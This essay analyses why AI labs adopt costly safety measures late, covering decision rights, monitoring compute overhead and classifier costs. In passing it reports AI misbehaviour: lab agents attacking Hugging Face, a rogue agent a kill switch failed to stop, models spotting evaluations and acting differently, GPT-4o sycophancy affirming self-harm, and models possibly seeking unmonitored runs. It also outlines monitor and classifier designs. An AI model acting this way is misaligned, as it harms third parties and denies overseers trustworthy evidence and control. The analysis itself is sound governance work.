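# Organisational obstacles to adopting costly safety measures at AI labs

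## What is a costly safety measure, and who decides on it?

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. People inside a lab often know of a change that would lower the risk from its models, but the lab adopts it late, in part or not at all. Sometimes the lab has good reasons. In other cases, the cause is how the company divides its money, staff and authority. Outsiders usually find it hard to tell which.

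Suppose a safety team asks to monitor all internal use of the lab's models, with automated and human review to detect and stop harmful actions. A research team replies that this will slow training. Even if both teams agree that the monitoring works and the training matters, someone still has to decide whether to reduce the monitoring or slow the training, and by how much.

OpenAI's monitoring had a gap of roughly this kind until the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its most capable models and on their reinforcement learning runs, in which a model tries actions and is rewarded for desired outcomes. OpenAI considered these uses the riskiest because they can combine a capable model with tools and network access. It left some other runs in which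 models used tools unmonitored. Covering the riskiest uses first is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget. OpenAI widened the coverage after its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's rules.

### Five kinds of cost

A costly safety measure is a change that lowers risk but uses compute, staff, time or product quality that the lab would otherwise spend on something else. A lab divides its compute, the processing capacity for training and running models, among its teams. A monitor is therefore costly even at a very rich company, because the chips that run it are not training the next model. A costly measure may still be worth adopting, since many but not all of them prevent harm that outweighs the resources they use.

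OpenAI's changes of 2026 illustrate most of the kinds of cost, including compute. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for inference (running a model rather than training it). That figure applies only to the monitored workloads, not to everything the company runs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company will not bill customers for the monitoring, so OpenAI bears the cost itself.

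After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted any run in its research clusters where its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then spent staff time reviewing the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI also delayed development by pausing RL training for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

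A safety measure can reduce product quality. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an AI agent in Chrome that must ask the user before it makes a payment, posts on social media or uses a password. Google presents this as control for the user, which it is, but it also makes the agent less useful to someone who wanted to hand over the whole task.

The fifth kind, compliance overhead, is the extra work that a measure creates for people outside the team that introduced it. When OpenAI's monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A researcher who did not ask for the monitor may have to answer its alarms, and may lose part of a day's run if an alarm leads to a pause.

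These costs come out of budgets controlled by different people. Even a measure whose total cost looks small can need agreement from the person who allocates compute, the manager whose engineers will build it and the product lead whose launch will be delayed.

### The parts of a lab

Capability researchers design and train new models. Product teams turn the models into services and are responsible for launches and revenue. Security staff protect the computers and keep the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from being stolen. Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities, train them to behave as intended and build safeguards such as monitors. Executives set priorities across these teams, and a board oversees the executives.

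In practice "the safety team" is several teams with several heads. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate roles for a head of safety systems, a head of preparedness, a chief information security officer and a chief compliance officer, any of whom may propose changes to the framework. The head of preparedness leads the technical work of anticipating severe harms from new models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Any of these people could propose a monitor, and each would have other projects that need the same engineers.

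Reporting lines also change. By August 2026, after a series of departures, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman oversaw the consumer and enterprise product teams and the infrastructure buildout, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. A safety team can make a lot of progress by persuading one person with this much authority, but it may have few others to appeal to if he says no.

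On paper, these parts are connected by the lab's safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the usual components. The lab identifies capability levels that could bring severe harm, tests whether a model has reached them, and prepares safeguards for when it does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each category of risk. In cybersecurity, a model counts as "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

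Cost is an explicit consideration in parts of these documents. Google DeepMind recommends very strict security for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, and accepts that this may carry "substantial innovation costs". For a model that has only sped up AI development, it cites the same costs as a reason to recommend a lower level of security. These recommendations don't show whether a company would follow its framework under pressure to launch a model.

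### The path of a proposal

The monitor first needs compute. OpenAI makes its chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, responsible for resourcing its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a similar duty to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". Neither policy specifies an amount. A refusal at this stage may not be obvious, because the team may receive less compute than it asked for and monitor fewer runs.

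An approved monitor still needs engineers to connect it to training software that other people maintain, and it provides no protection if none are assigned. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty, and publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, partly as a "forcing function" for work that is otherwise hard to prioritise and resource. It says such work needs collaboration and sometimes sacrifices from several parts of the company, and can cut across immediate commercial priorities. One of its plans closely resembles the monitor in the opening example: Anthropic would log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, a state it calls "eyes on everything". The Roadmap's goals are public targets on which Anthropic grades itself, but Anthropic says they are not hard commitments.

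The order of the queue is itself a decision about safety. While OpenAI was moving its research to more secure environments in August 2026, many Astra workloads had to wait their turn, and the company chose to move safety and alignment work first. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.)

The model then goes through a release review before launch. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, receives one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. It may recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest others. The group also commits to keeping its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so its advice already takes disruption to other teams into account.

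A release review comes late for a monitor on internal use, though, because the lab's own staff and systems may have been using the model for some time before anyone plans a launch. The frameworks close part of this gap. OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, before large-scale internal deployment of a High-level cyber model. Google DeepMind reviews "high-risk internal deployments", such as the use of a model to automate AI research, but does not make those deployment safeguards a condition of further development. A proposal to monitor ordinary training runs can therefore fall outside every scheduled review, and its backers then have to arrange for a decision themselves.

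Executives make the final decision on large or disputed requests. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions under its framework, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Google's documents are less clear about who decides. Its *Progress Report* names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, while the *Frontier Safety Framework* assigns the acceptance of risk to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the framework's new governance section, which is a single paragraph, as "thin".

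### Advising, blocking and deciding

A team involved in a decision may have the power to advise, block or decide. The decision-makers hear an advisory team's recommendation but can reject it. A team with blocking power can hold up an action until someone meets a condition. A team with the power to decide commits the lab's resources and accepts the remaining risk.

Safety teams usually advise rather than decide. OpenAI says its leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair, and its members for one-year terms. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a Responsibility and Safety Council co-chaired by the chief operating officer assesses projects against the company's AI principles and advises the teams that run them. Google's AGI Futures Council also gives only "perspectives and recommendations",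 even though it includes senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Boards tend to hold the formal blocking power. In May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board, which would make recommendations to the full board and included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). By September the company had made it an independent oversight committee without him. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The 2025 framework goes further and lets the board reverse a leadership decision or order a different course. The 30-minute rule for alarms gives staff a much smaller blocking power, which covers one activity at a time and is shared by the safety team and the researchers.

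Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the clearest exception to the pattern, since the officer must approve development and release decisions, not just comment on them. Anthropic also needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second oversight body, if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this rule the same way.

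The power to block a launch is of limited help to a team that wants a monitor, because delaying a launch does not provide chips or engineers. It helps mainly when whoever holds that power makes the release conditional on the monitor. Even then, a delay is a drastic response to a dispute over, say, a few unmonitored training runs.

There is a fair argument for leaving the decision with executives. A safety team may understand the risk best, but it does not bear the loss when a measure cuts into training, and somebody has to weigh one against the other. Google DeepMind holds that safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of a risk, "balancing safety with innovation". But the executive who weighs them also answers for launch dates and revenue. A board that can reverse the decision offers some protection if it learns of the decision in time, though it may never hear about a monitor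 that was postponed in favour of other engineering work.

### Leadership support

Leadership support here means executives' decisions to give a measure compute, staff or authority, or to accept a delay for it. For the monitor, it would mean a reserved share of compute, named engineers relieved of their other tasks, the right to stop a run, and a later date for the next model if the work takes longer than planned. An executive sponsor, a senior person who argues for a team when the company divides its resources, can help obtain these things, but the sponsor's sympathy alone does not count as leadership support.

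Public statements are weak evidence of support because they are easy to make and don't commit any specific person to giving something up. Even a precise promise may not be kept. OpenAI announced that over four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to a team working on the control of AI systems far more capable than people. Half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that compute.

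A company's statement deserves more weight when it describes something the company has already given up, in terms that someone could later check. OpenAI's August 2026 account gives the length of a pause, an estimated overhead and a list of the runs its monitoring must cover, which is much more than a declaration that safety matters. But it is still the company's own account, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders cannot verify such claims from public information. They list compute allocation and governance records among the confidential material that independent auditors would need to see. Those records would show whether a monitor received the share of compute that an executive promised.

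## Which measures can a lab adopt now, and which need years of research?

A safety team that requests monitoring can tell an executive how many chips and engineers it needs and when it could start. A team that wants to align AI systems more capable than people cannot give these estimates, because nobody yet knows what the finished method would look like.

The monitor is a ready measure because people already know the method and existing staff could put it in place within weeks or months. The alignment work is a research programme on an unsolved problem and may produce nothing to adopt. Critics who say a lab neglects safety may mean either one, and the remedies differ. More money may help a research programme, but a fully funded ready measure can still lack the agreement of the people whose work it would change.

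### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the two apart.

- Does anyone know how to do it? Companies have logged and reviewed activity on their computers for decades, so wider monitoring passes, although AI agents give reviewers new things to look for.
- Can existing staff install it? A measure that depends on a new building or a chip that nobody sells is not ready, even if engineers understand it well.
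- Can anyone tell whether it is in place? An auditor can count the training runs that a monitor covers. It is much harder to check whether a lab "prioritises alignment".
- Does it help if the lab leaves it half finished? A monitor on half the runs can catch problems in that half. Half of a new alignment method may be useless.

| Measure | Does anyone know how? | Can existing staff install it? | Can anyone tell it is in place? | Does half of it help? |
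|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider monitoring of internal use | Yes | Yes, if engineers get the time | Yes, by counting the runs it covers | Yes, for those runs |
| Stricter access to model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, from permission records | Partly: a forgotten copy can still leak |
| Longer pre-release testing | Yes, but tests cannot rule out harm | Yes | Yes, from dates and test reports | Yes, each test may find a problem |
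| Security against state attackers | Largely | No, it needs buildings, hardware and outside help | Partly, through inspections and simulated attacks | Partly: it stops weaker attackers |
| Interpretability (working out from a model's internal calculations why it behaves as it does) | For some narrow questions | Specialists can use today's tools | Hard, with no agreed sign of success | Sometimes |
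| Alignment of systems more capable than people | No | No | No | Unclear |

These answers are judgements. A lab has to test safeguards as well as install them, because a measure can be in place without working. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, cites an automatic "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue AI agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

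Longer testing is the most debatable case. Any lab can add a month of tests now, but what those tests would reveal depends partly on research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that the worst behaviour found in tests sets only a lower limit on how badly a model could behave. It mentions a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

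Some models also detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. When the evaluation company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model often wrote that it suspected a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. More weeks of the same tests would not have solved that problem, though they might have exposed others. A lab can therefore adopt longer testing now, but the benefit is uncertain.

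### Security against state attackers

Protecting model weights from the best-resourced governments relies largely on known methods but takes years. The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which the research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at AI companies. It defines five security levels. Level 1 covers amateur attackers. A lab at level 3 can probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, and a lab at level 5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

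RAND did not include solutions in security level 5 if they needed novel research or might prove infeasible, but it still concluded that nobody could reach the level in 2024. Except in production use, the lab would have to keep the model weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, and it would have to supervise everyone with physical access. It would need eight independent layers of security, compared with two at level 3. It would also have to develop key software and hardware itself or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. Some of the equipment still needed development, and RAND thought labs would probably need help from the national security community.

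Estimates of the time required have changed little. SecurityWeek reported in June 2024 that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place, or until about 2029. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns level 5 into specific requirements and aims for that level of protection by 2028 or 2029, a target that assumes labs start early. The first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce because a lab must plan these years ahead. It adds to an existing US government catalogue of security controls, so an organisation that already uses the catalogue can see what is new. This supports the view that most of the difficulty lies in construction, purchasing and organisation rather than in science.

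A lab can start work on level 5 now, though the protection will take years to put in place. If it waits until it has a model that needs level 5, it will be years late. RAND generally recommends that organisations put mature versions of one level's controls in place before they invest in the next. That is sensible advice for software and staff training, but a lab may have to order a data centre long before it has finished the lower levels.

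Labs can nonetheless adopt much of the programme now. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that labs sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Removing those copies requires no new technology, and RAND's level 2 includes limiting storage to a small number of controlled, monitored systems. The benefit of such steps depends on how completely the lab carries them out, because a thief will look for any copy left behind. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Gaps in monitoring matter less when the danger is an accident, because nobody is trying to exploit them, though a model that is trying to avoid detection might seek out unmonitored runs.

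Known methods also work less well for protecting a lab's ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) also proposes five security levels for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. A lab cannot lock an insight inside a data centre as it can weights, because a researcher could pass it on in a short conversation or a visitor could read it off a screen. Protecting insights therefore requires more changes to how colleagues talk and work together.

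### Readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. A person or another model can read this text and look for signs of trouble. Apollo could see that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, because the model wrote that it did.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable takes a lab little effort today, because models already reason in words. Staff mostly need to avoid making that reasoning unreliable. For example, if a lab rewards a model in training for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking text without changing what it does.

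Keeping a model's reasoning readable may require greater sacrifices later. Suppose researchers find that a model performs better when it carries its intermediate steps forward as numbers instead of words. A lab that wanted to keep the reasoning readable would have to give up that improvement, perhaps while a competitor adopted it. A promise made today would not settle that choice, but the lab could at least make it harder to miss by requiring a named executive to approve any change that makes the reasoning less readable.

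This apparently simple measure also involves a research problem. Casper and colleagues list keeping written reasoning honest, as well as readable, as a priority. Anyone can see whether the text is in English, but no one can yet be sure that it reflects what led the model to act. A lab can therefore preserve the text now, but it won't know how far to rely on it.

### From research result to ready measure

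Some measures start as research and become ordinary engineering. Confidential computing was partway through that change in 2024. It keeps data encrypted and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step for protecting model weights, and RAND judged it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. The principle was known, but someone still had to make it work reliably with the chips and software that labs use.

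Access for outside auditors is at a similar stage. According to Casper and colleagues, a lab can let auditors examine a model thoroughly while protecting its trade secrets. But labs still have to work out how much access each kind of evaluation needs and build systems to provide it. Safety classifiers, which screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, are further along and have become cheaper to run as engineers improved them.

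This middle stage is easy to neglect. A researcher may consider a problem solved once an experiment works, while a product engineer may consider the method unfinished until it is fast and reliable and has someone to maintain it. If neither is responsible for the work in between, the method can go unused for years after publication while the lab truthfully says it is funding work on the problem. It helps to ask early who will do the engineering, and by what date.

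### Why the two kinds fail differently

A lab can leave a research programme short of resources without visibly refusing it anything. The team hires fewer people than it planned, waits longer for compute or loses a senior researcher to another project. Because the team never had a deadline, these shortages don't make it miss one. If the programme produces nothing, managers can't easily tell whether the idea was bad or the team had too few resources. Outsiders didn't hear that OpenAI's Superalignment team had gone without its promised compute until the team's leaders were leaving.

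A measure that a lab can adopt now meets more open resistance because staff can see how it will affect their work. The experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed on the measures for security levels 1 and 2. At levels 4 and 5, they disagreed most about measures that they expected to significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. For example, they were divided over how many people should be authorised to access the model weights. Some insisted that a lab could not secure its weights without cutting that number sharply, for instance to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

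Another heated argument was about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters thought the limit would be extremely useful and that a lab could introduce it without much trouble for legitimate users. Opponents said it would not work and would severely harm those users.

The experts disagreed about the measures' benefits as well as their drawbacks, so it would be unfair to treat all this as self-interest. A researcher who objects to losing access may also have a better solution, such as the restricted interface RAND suggests, which lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult. This eases the conflict between security and productivity. Still, when experts disagree this much, anyone the measures would burden has a respectable reason to ask for more time. By level 4, RAND expects the security team to have the power to refuse compromises that other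 parts of the organisation want.

A lab may find it easier to fund safety research than to adopt a safety measure now. A new research team needs salaries and compute, but no product manager has to delay a launch for it and no engineer has to answer its alarms. The team can also publish papers and attract recruits. Casper and colleagues argue that shared research priorities often serve every party "at little to no competitive cost", and they rightly see this as a reason for rivals to cooperate. For the same reason, a company might endorse a research agenda more readily than a monitor that slows its next training run.

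A lab may hold this preference in good faith. Research may lead to a cheaper monitor, and some risks have no measure ready to adopt. But if a lab is asked why it lacks a safeguard it already knows how to build, pointing to its research budget is a poor answer.

### Known methods and new science

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its steering committee of 14 includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Andrew Yao. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance contributed, as did people from government AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. The document lists them as contributors rather than signatories, and they did not all agree on how to rank the research priorities, so an employee's participation is not an admission by the lab.

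Casper and colleagues write in the summary that many recent AI incidents were "preventable with existing methods". In the technical chapter, they say more cautiously that some incidents could "likely" have been prevented with prompting, further training, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring. They do not show which method would have prevented which incident, so the claim rests mostly on the contributors' expertise. In the conclusion, they add that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives were not enough to prevent them.

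Casper and colleagues' best evidence concerns AI-generated sexual images made without the subject's consent. Most models that reputable developers keep under their own control block requests for such images, while some commercial providers lack effective safeguards. If one company can block these requests, another probably could too. Casper and colleagues describe the science as comparatively mature, and say the main constraints are standardisation, adoption and building safeguards that users can't easily remove. Building such safeguards is still a technical problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

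Other incidents support the claim less clearly. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect that its model GPT-4o flattered users excessively, to the point of affirming self-harm in some cases. Better use of existing tests might have caught this, but Casper and colleagues also want research into faster and broader ways to find risks that a developer has not thought of. They call for studies of the internal processes that leave safeguards absent or inadequate as well. There is little systematic evidence on these processes because audits of how whole organisations manage safety are still uncommon.

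Robinson puts more weight on unsolved research problems. He helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted by Mint, he calls for "new science" to ensure that models make safe choices when people are not watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. One of his reasons, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, is that a model may recognise an alignment test, score well, and behave completely differently in real use.

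He also wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, such as nuclear power and aviation. This measure is much closer to ready, since a lab could hire such experts within months. The redundancy he admires, which keeps one failure from leading to disaster, resembles RAND's independent layers of security.

So Robinson and the Singapore contributors agree on much. The contributors accept that research still has critical progress to make, but they doubt that a lack of science is the main obstacle to managing risk today. Robinson's demand for new science concerns the next models, for which existing methods may well be less useful. Testing is informative only if a model behaves the same way outside the test. Monitoring depends on reviewers who can follow what the model is doing, and Casper and colleagues note that labs increasingly give this oversight to other AI systems,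 which people may also struggle to check. A lab could adopt every measure that is ready now and still lack good grounds for trusting a much more capable model.

One reasonable objection to waiting for the science is that nobody has specified how much would be enough. Another is that developers often discover a model's unexpected abilities and tendencies only after they have built and released it. This is an argument for what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. Robinson answers that the time for trial and error is over. His case is strongest for irreversible failures, such as a permanent loss of control over an AI system, because a lab can't learn from those and improve the next release.

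According to Mint, OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with external evaluators and its real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. External evaluation and monitoring are available now, but they do not supply the science that Robinson wants. A pause could give researchers time to work on it. OpenAI could fund that research without disturbing its product teams. Robinson's condition would disrupt the company far more, because OpenAI would have to postpone its next generation of models until the research succeeded, and nobody knows when that would be.

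## What do safety measures cost, and who pays inside the company?

A lab that waited for new alignment science might lose a generation of models. Most safety measures cost far less, but labs seldom publish the costs, and the few public figures are easy to misread. Even accurate figures would not explain every refusal to adopt a measure, because the team that bears the cost is often not the one that benefits.

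### The safety tax

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system compared with a less safe one. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. The earliest use in Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* is from an August 2019 talk in which Christiano described a tension between an AI that reliably tries to do what he wants and one that is competent.

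LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* points out that the word "tax" can mislead, because an alignment tax includes developer time, compute and performance as well as money. If the tax were zero, a lab would have no reason to release the less safe version. At its highest, making the system safe would destroy all its performance. According to the EA Forum, Christiano distinguished between getting developers to pay the tax, for example by persuading them one at a time, and finding ways to reduce it.

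Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he worked at OpenAI, distinguishes three forms the cost can take. One is the performance tax, where a safety measure makes the model worse at something. OpenAI found one in the first version of InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, which did worse on some tests of question answering and translation. The company removed most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the later training. Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra inference compute the safer model needs to match the original. If the safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice as much compute, so the tax is 100%.

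A development tax is the effort and money that go into making a model safe, such as researchers' time, compute and payments to the people who rate its answers. Using these resources for safety slows other development. Leike thought that most of this cost did not depend on the model's size, so a lab with larger models could spread it over a larger investment.

A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to make a trained model safe enough for customers, which delays the release. OpenAI shortened this period after its early models by reusing data and code, but Leike warned that more capable models would eventually need different methods, which the old tools would not speed up.

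The burden of a safety measure can be small in one respect and large in another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, which uses a similar division into performance, cost and date, rates training advanced AI systems to have human values highly on performance and fairly well on cost. But it expects this approach to take longer than other proposals to get working.

### What OpenAI's 20% means

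OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% covers only the monitored workloads, and the company did not say what share of its total compute those workloads use, according to The Next Web.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and monitors 40 of them (an invented share). The monitoring adds 20% of 40, or 8 units, so the lab needs 8% more compute to do the same work.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the overhead as a fifth of a computing cluster. That is too high even for a cluster where the lab monitors everything, because 20 units of monitoring on top of 100 units of work make up a sixth of the total.

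The 8% is an average for the company, and some teams may lose much more. Suppose the lab can't get more chips and tells the monitored teams to fit the monitoring into their existing 40 units. Those teams then have about 33 units for their own work and 7 for monitoring, so they lose a sixth of their experiments while the other teams lose none. If the executives spread the loss across the whole lab instead, each team gives up about 7% of its work. A reinforcement learning researcher might accept the monitor if the whole lab shares the loss, but oppose it if the monitored teams bear all of it.

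The 20% is also an average, and OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work. The system saves compute by starting with light detectors that read the model's internal activity and sending only suspicious cases to AI investigators, which use more compute. But according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, skip the light detectors and go straight to an AI reviewer. Monitoring this work probably takes more compute than monitoring runs that go through the detectors first.

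OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since it made its estimate in August. By November, it was monitoring its frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A lab's total bill can rise as it monitors more work, even if engineers lower the percentage.

Besides using compute, safety measures can add steps to researchers' work and interrupt it. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop any research job within 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that researchers must link every job involving AI agents to an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to run. The job also needs an identification number from Control Room before it can use a model. If the service fails, it blocks all such jobs. This is a sensible design for an emergency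 brake, but a fault in the safety system can halt research that complies with the rules.

Staff can also lose a useful tool. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended limited internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Employees who had been using the model to work faster lost access to it. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, wrote that the company had taken down a well-loved system "at expense to internal acceleration".

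### How Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper

The best public record of a safety measure's cost over time is for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, estimated that the first version of their classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model. They based this on the cost of processing a sample of real queries and assumed an efficient implementation. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, in a sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

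An early prototype refused far more, about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for a product team to accept. Sharma and colleagues reduced this by adding many more harmless topics to the constitution, adjusting the threshold at which the classifiers intervene, and making the training examples more varied. They also built the classifiers from a smaller model, which reduced compute. The 0.38-point figure is for rules about chemical weapons only. Under the prototype's broader rules, the improved method still refused about 1.74% of traffic.

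A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that a new version of the classifiers would add roughly 1% compute overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The new version refused 0.05% of queries during a month of trials on real traffic.

Part of the fall from 23.7% to 1% may be because Opus 4.0 is more expensive to run than the Sonnet model that the first version guarded, so the same classifier would add a smaller percentage to the running cost. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by rebuilding the 2025 design and measuring three newer ones against it.

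| Design | Compute compared with the 2025 design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers (2025 design, rebuilt) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier first, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe first, then the probe and a stronger classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

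Cunningham and colleagues first changed the safeguard to use a single classifier that examined both sides of a conversation. This caught more attempts to get round the safeguard, but used 50% more compute.

They then cut the cost by screening all traffic with a smaller classifier and passing only about a tenth of it to the stronger one. The smaller classifier could raise many false alarms because it did not refuse anything itself. Much of the saving came from newer underlying models and more efficient software. An updated version of the stronger classifier by itself cost a third as much as the single classifier it replaced.

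By this point the cheap screen accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, so they replaced it with a linear probe. The probe takes numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes, multiplies them by learned weights, and adds them up to score how suspicious the conversation looks. Because it reuses the model's own calculations, it adds almost nothing to the cost. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier.

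Testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in the final system than in any of the others. Anthropic's headline figure is an 87% drop in refusals from the original rate of 0.38%, but the drop was only about a third compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, and the final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

These averages also don't show which users are refused most often. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in mistaken refusals for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemistry teacher might run into the safeguard regularly even though most users would never notice it.

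Anthropic reduced the running cost by spending more on development. Cunningham and colleagues credit 14 of the paper's 29 authors with work on infrastructure for the probes and classifiers. A manager who rejected the measure in 2025 because of its 23.7% overhead would have had a reasonable objection to that version, but the overhead fell because people kept working on it. The overhead of other measures may not fall as quickly. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, already uses a first stage that needs little compute for much of its traffic, so its 20% figure includes some of the savings that Anthropic found.

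### Split incentives

A safety measure can be worth its cost to the company and still go unadopted because the wrong team has to pay for it.

Suppose a safety measure costs $20 million and lowers the chance of an accident that would cost the company $5 billion from 3% to 2%. On average, the measure saves the company 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, which leaves it $30 million ahead.

Now suppose the product team has to pay the whole $20 million, and the company credits it with a tenth of the benefit, or $5 million. The team would be $15 million worse off, so it refuses, even though its manager may care about safety and agree with every number in the proposal.

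The team's share of the benefit is small because an accident would hurt the whole company, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to other products. The team would also struggle to get credit for preventing an accident. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* notes that a company may wish after a failure that it had taken precautions, but beforehand the more obvious dangers are that a rival gets there first or that the precautions prove unnecessary.

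The measure is worth buying for the company if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 0.4 percentage points, but the product team would need a reduction of more than 4 points. The team will therefore turn down every measure at this price that lowers the chance by between 0.4 and 4 points, even though the company as a whole would benefit.

Executives can fix this problem by paying from a central budget, which leaves the product team with a small benefit and no bill. Lost time and extra work are harder to shift than money. Executives can't use that budget to give a product lead back a lost month or to answer a researcher's alarms.

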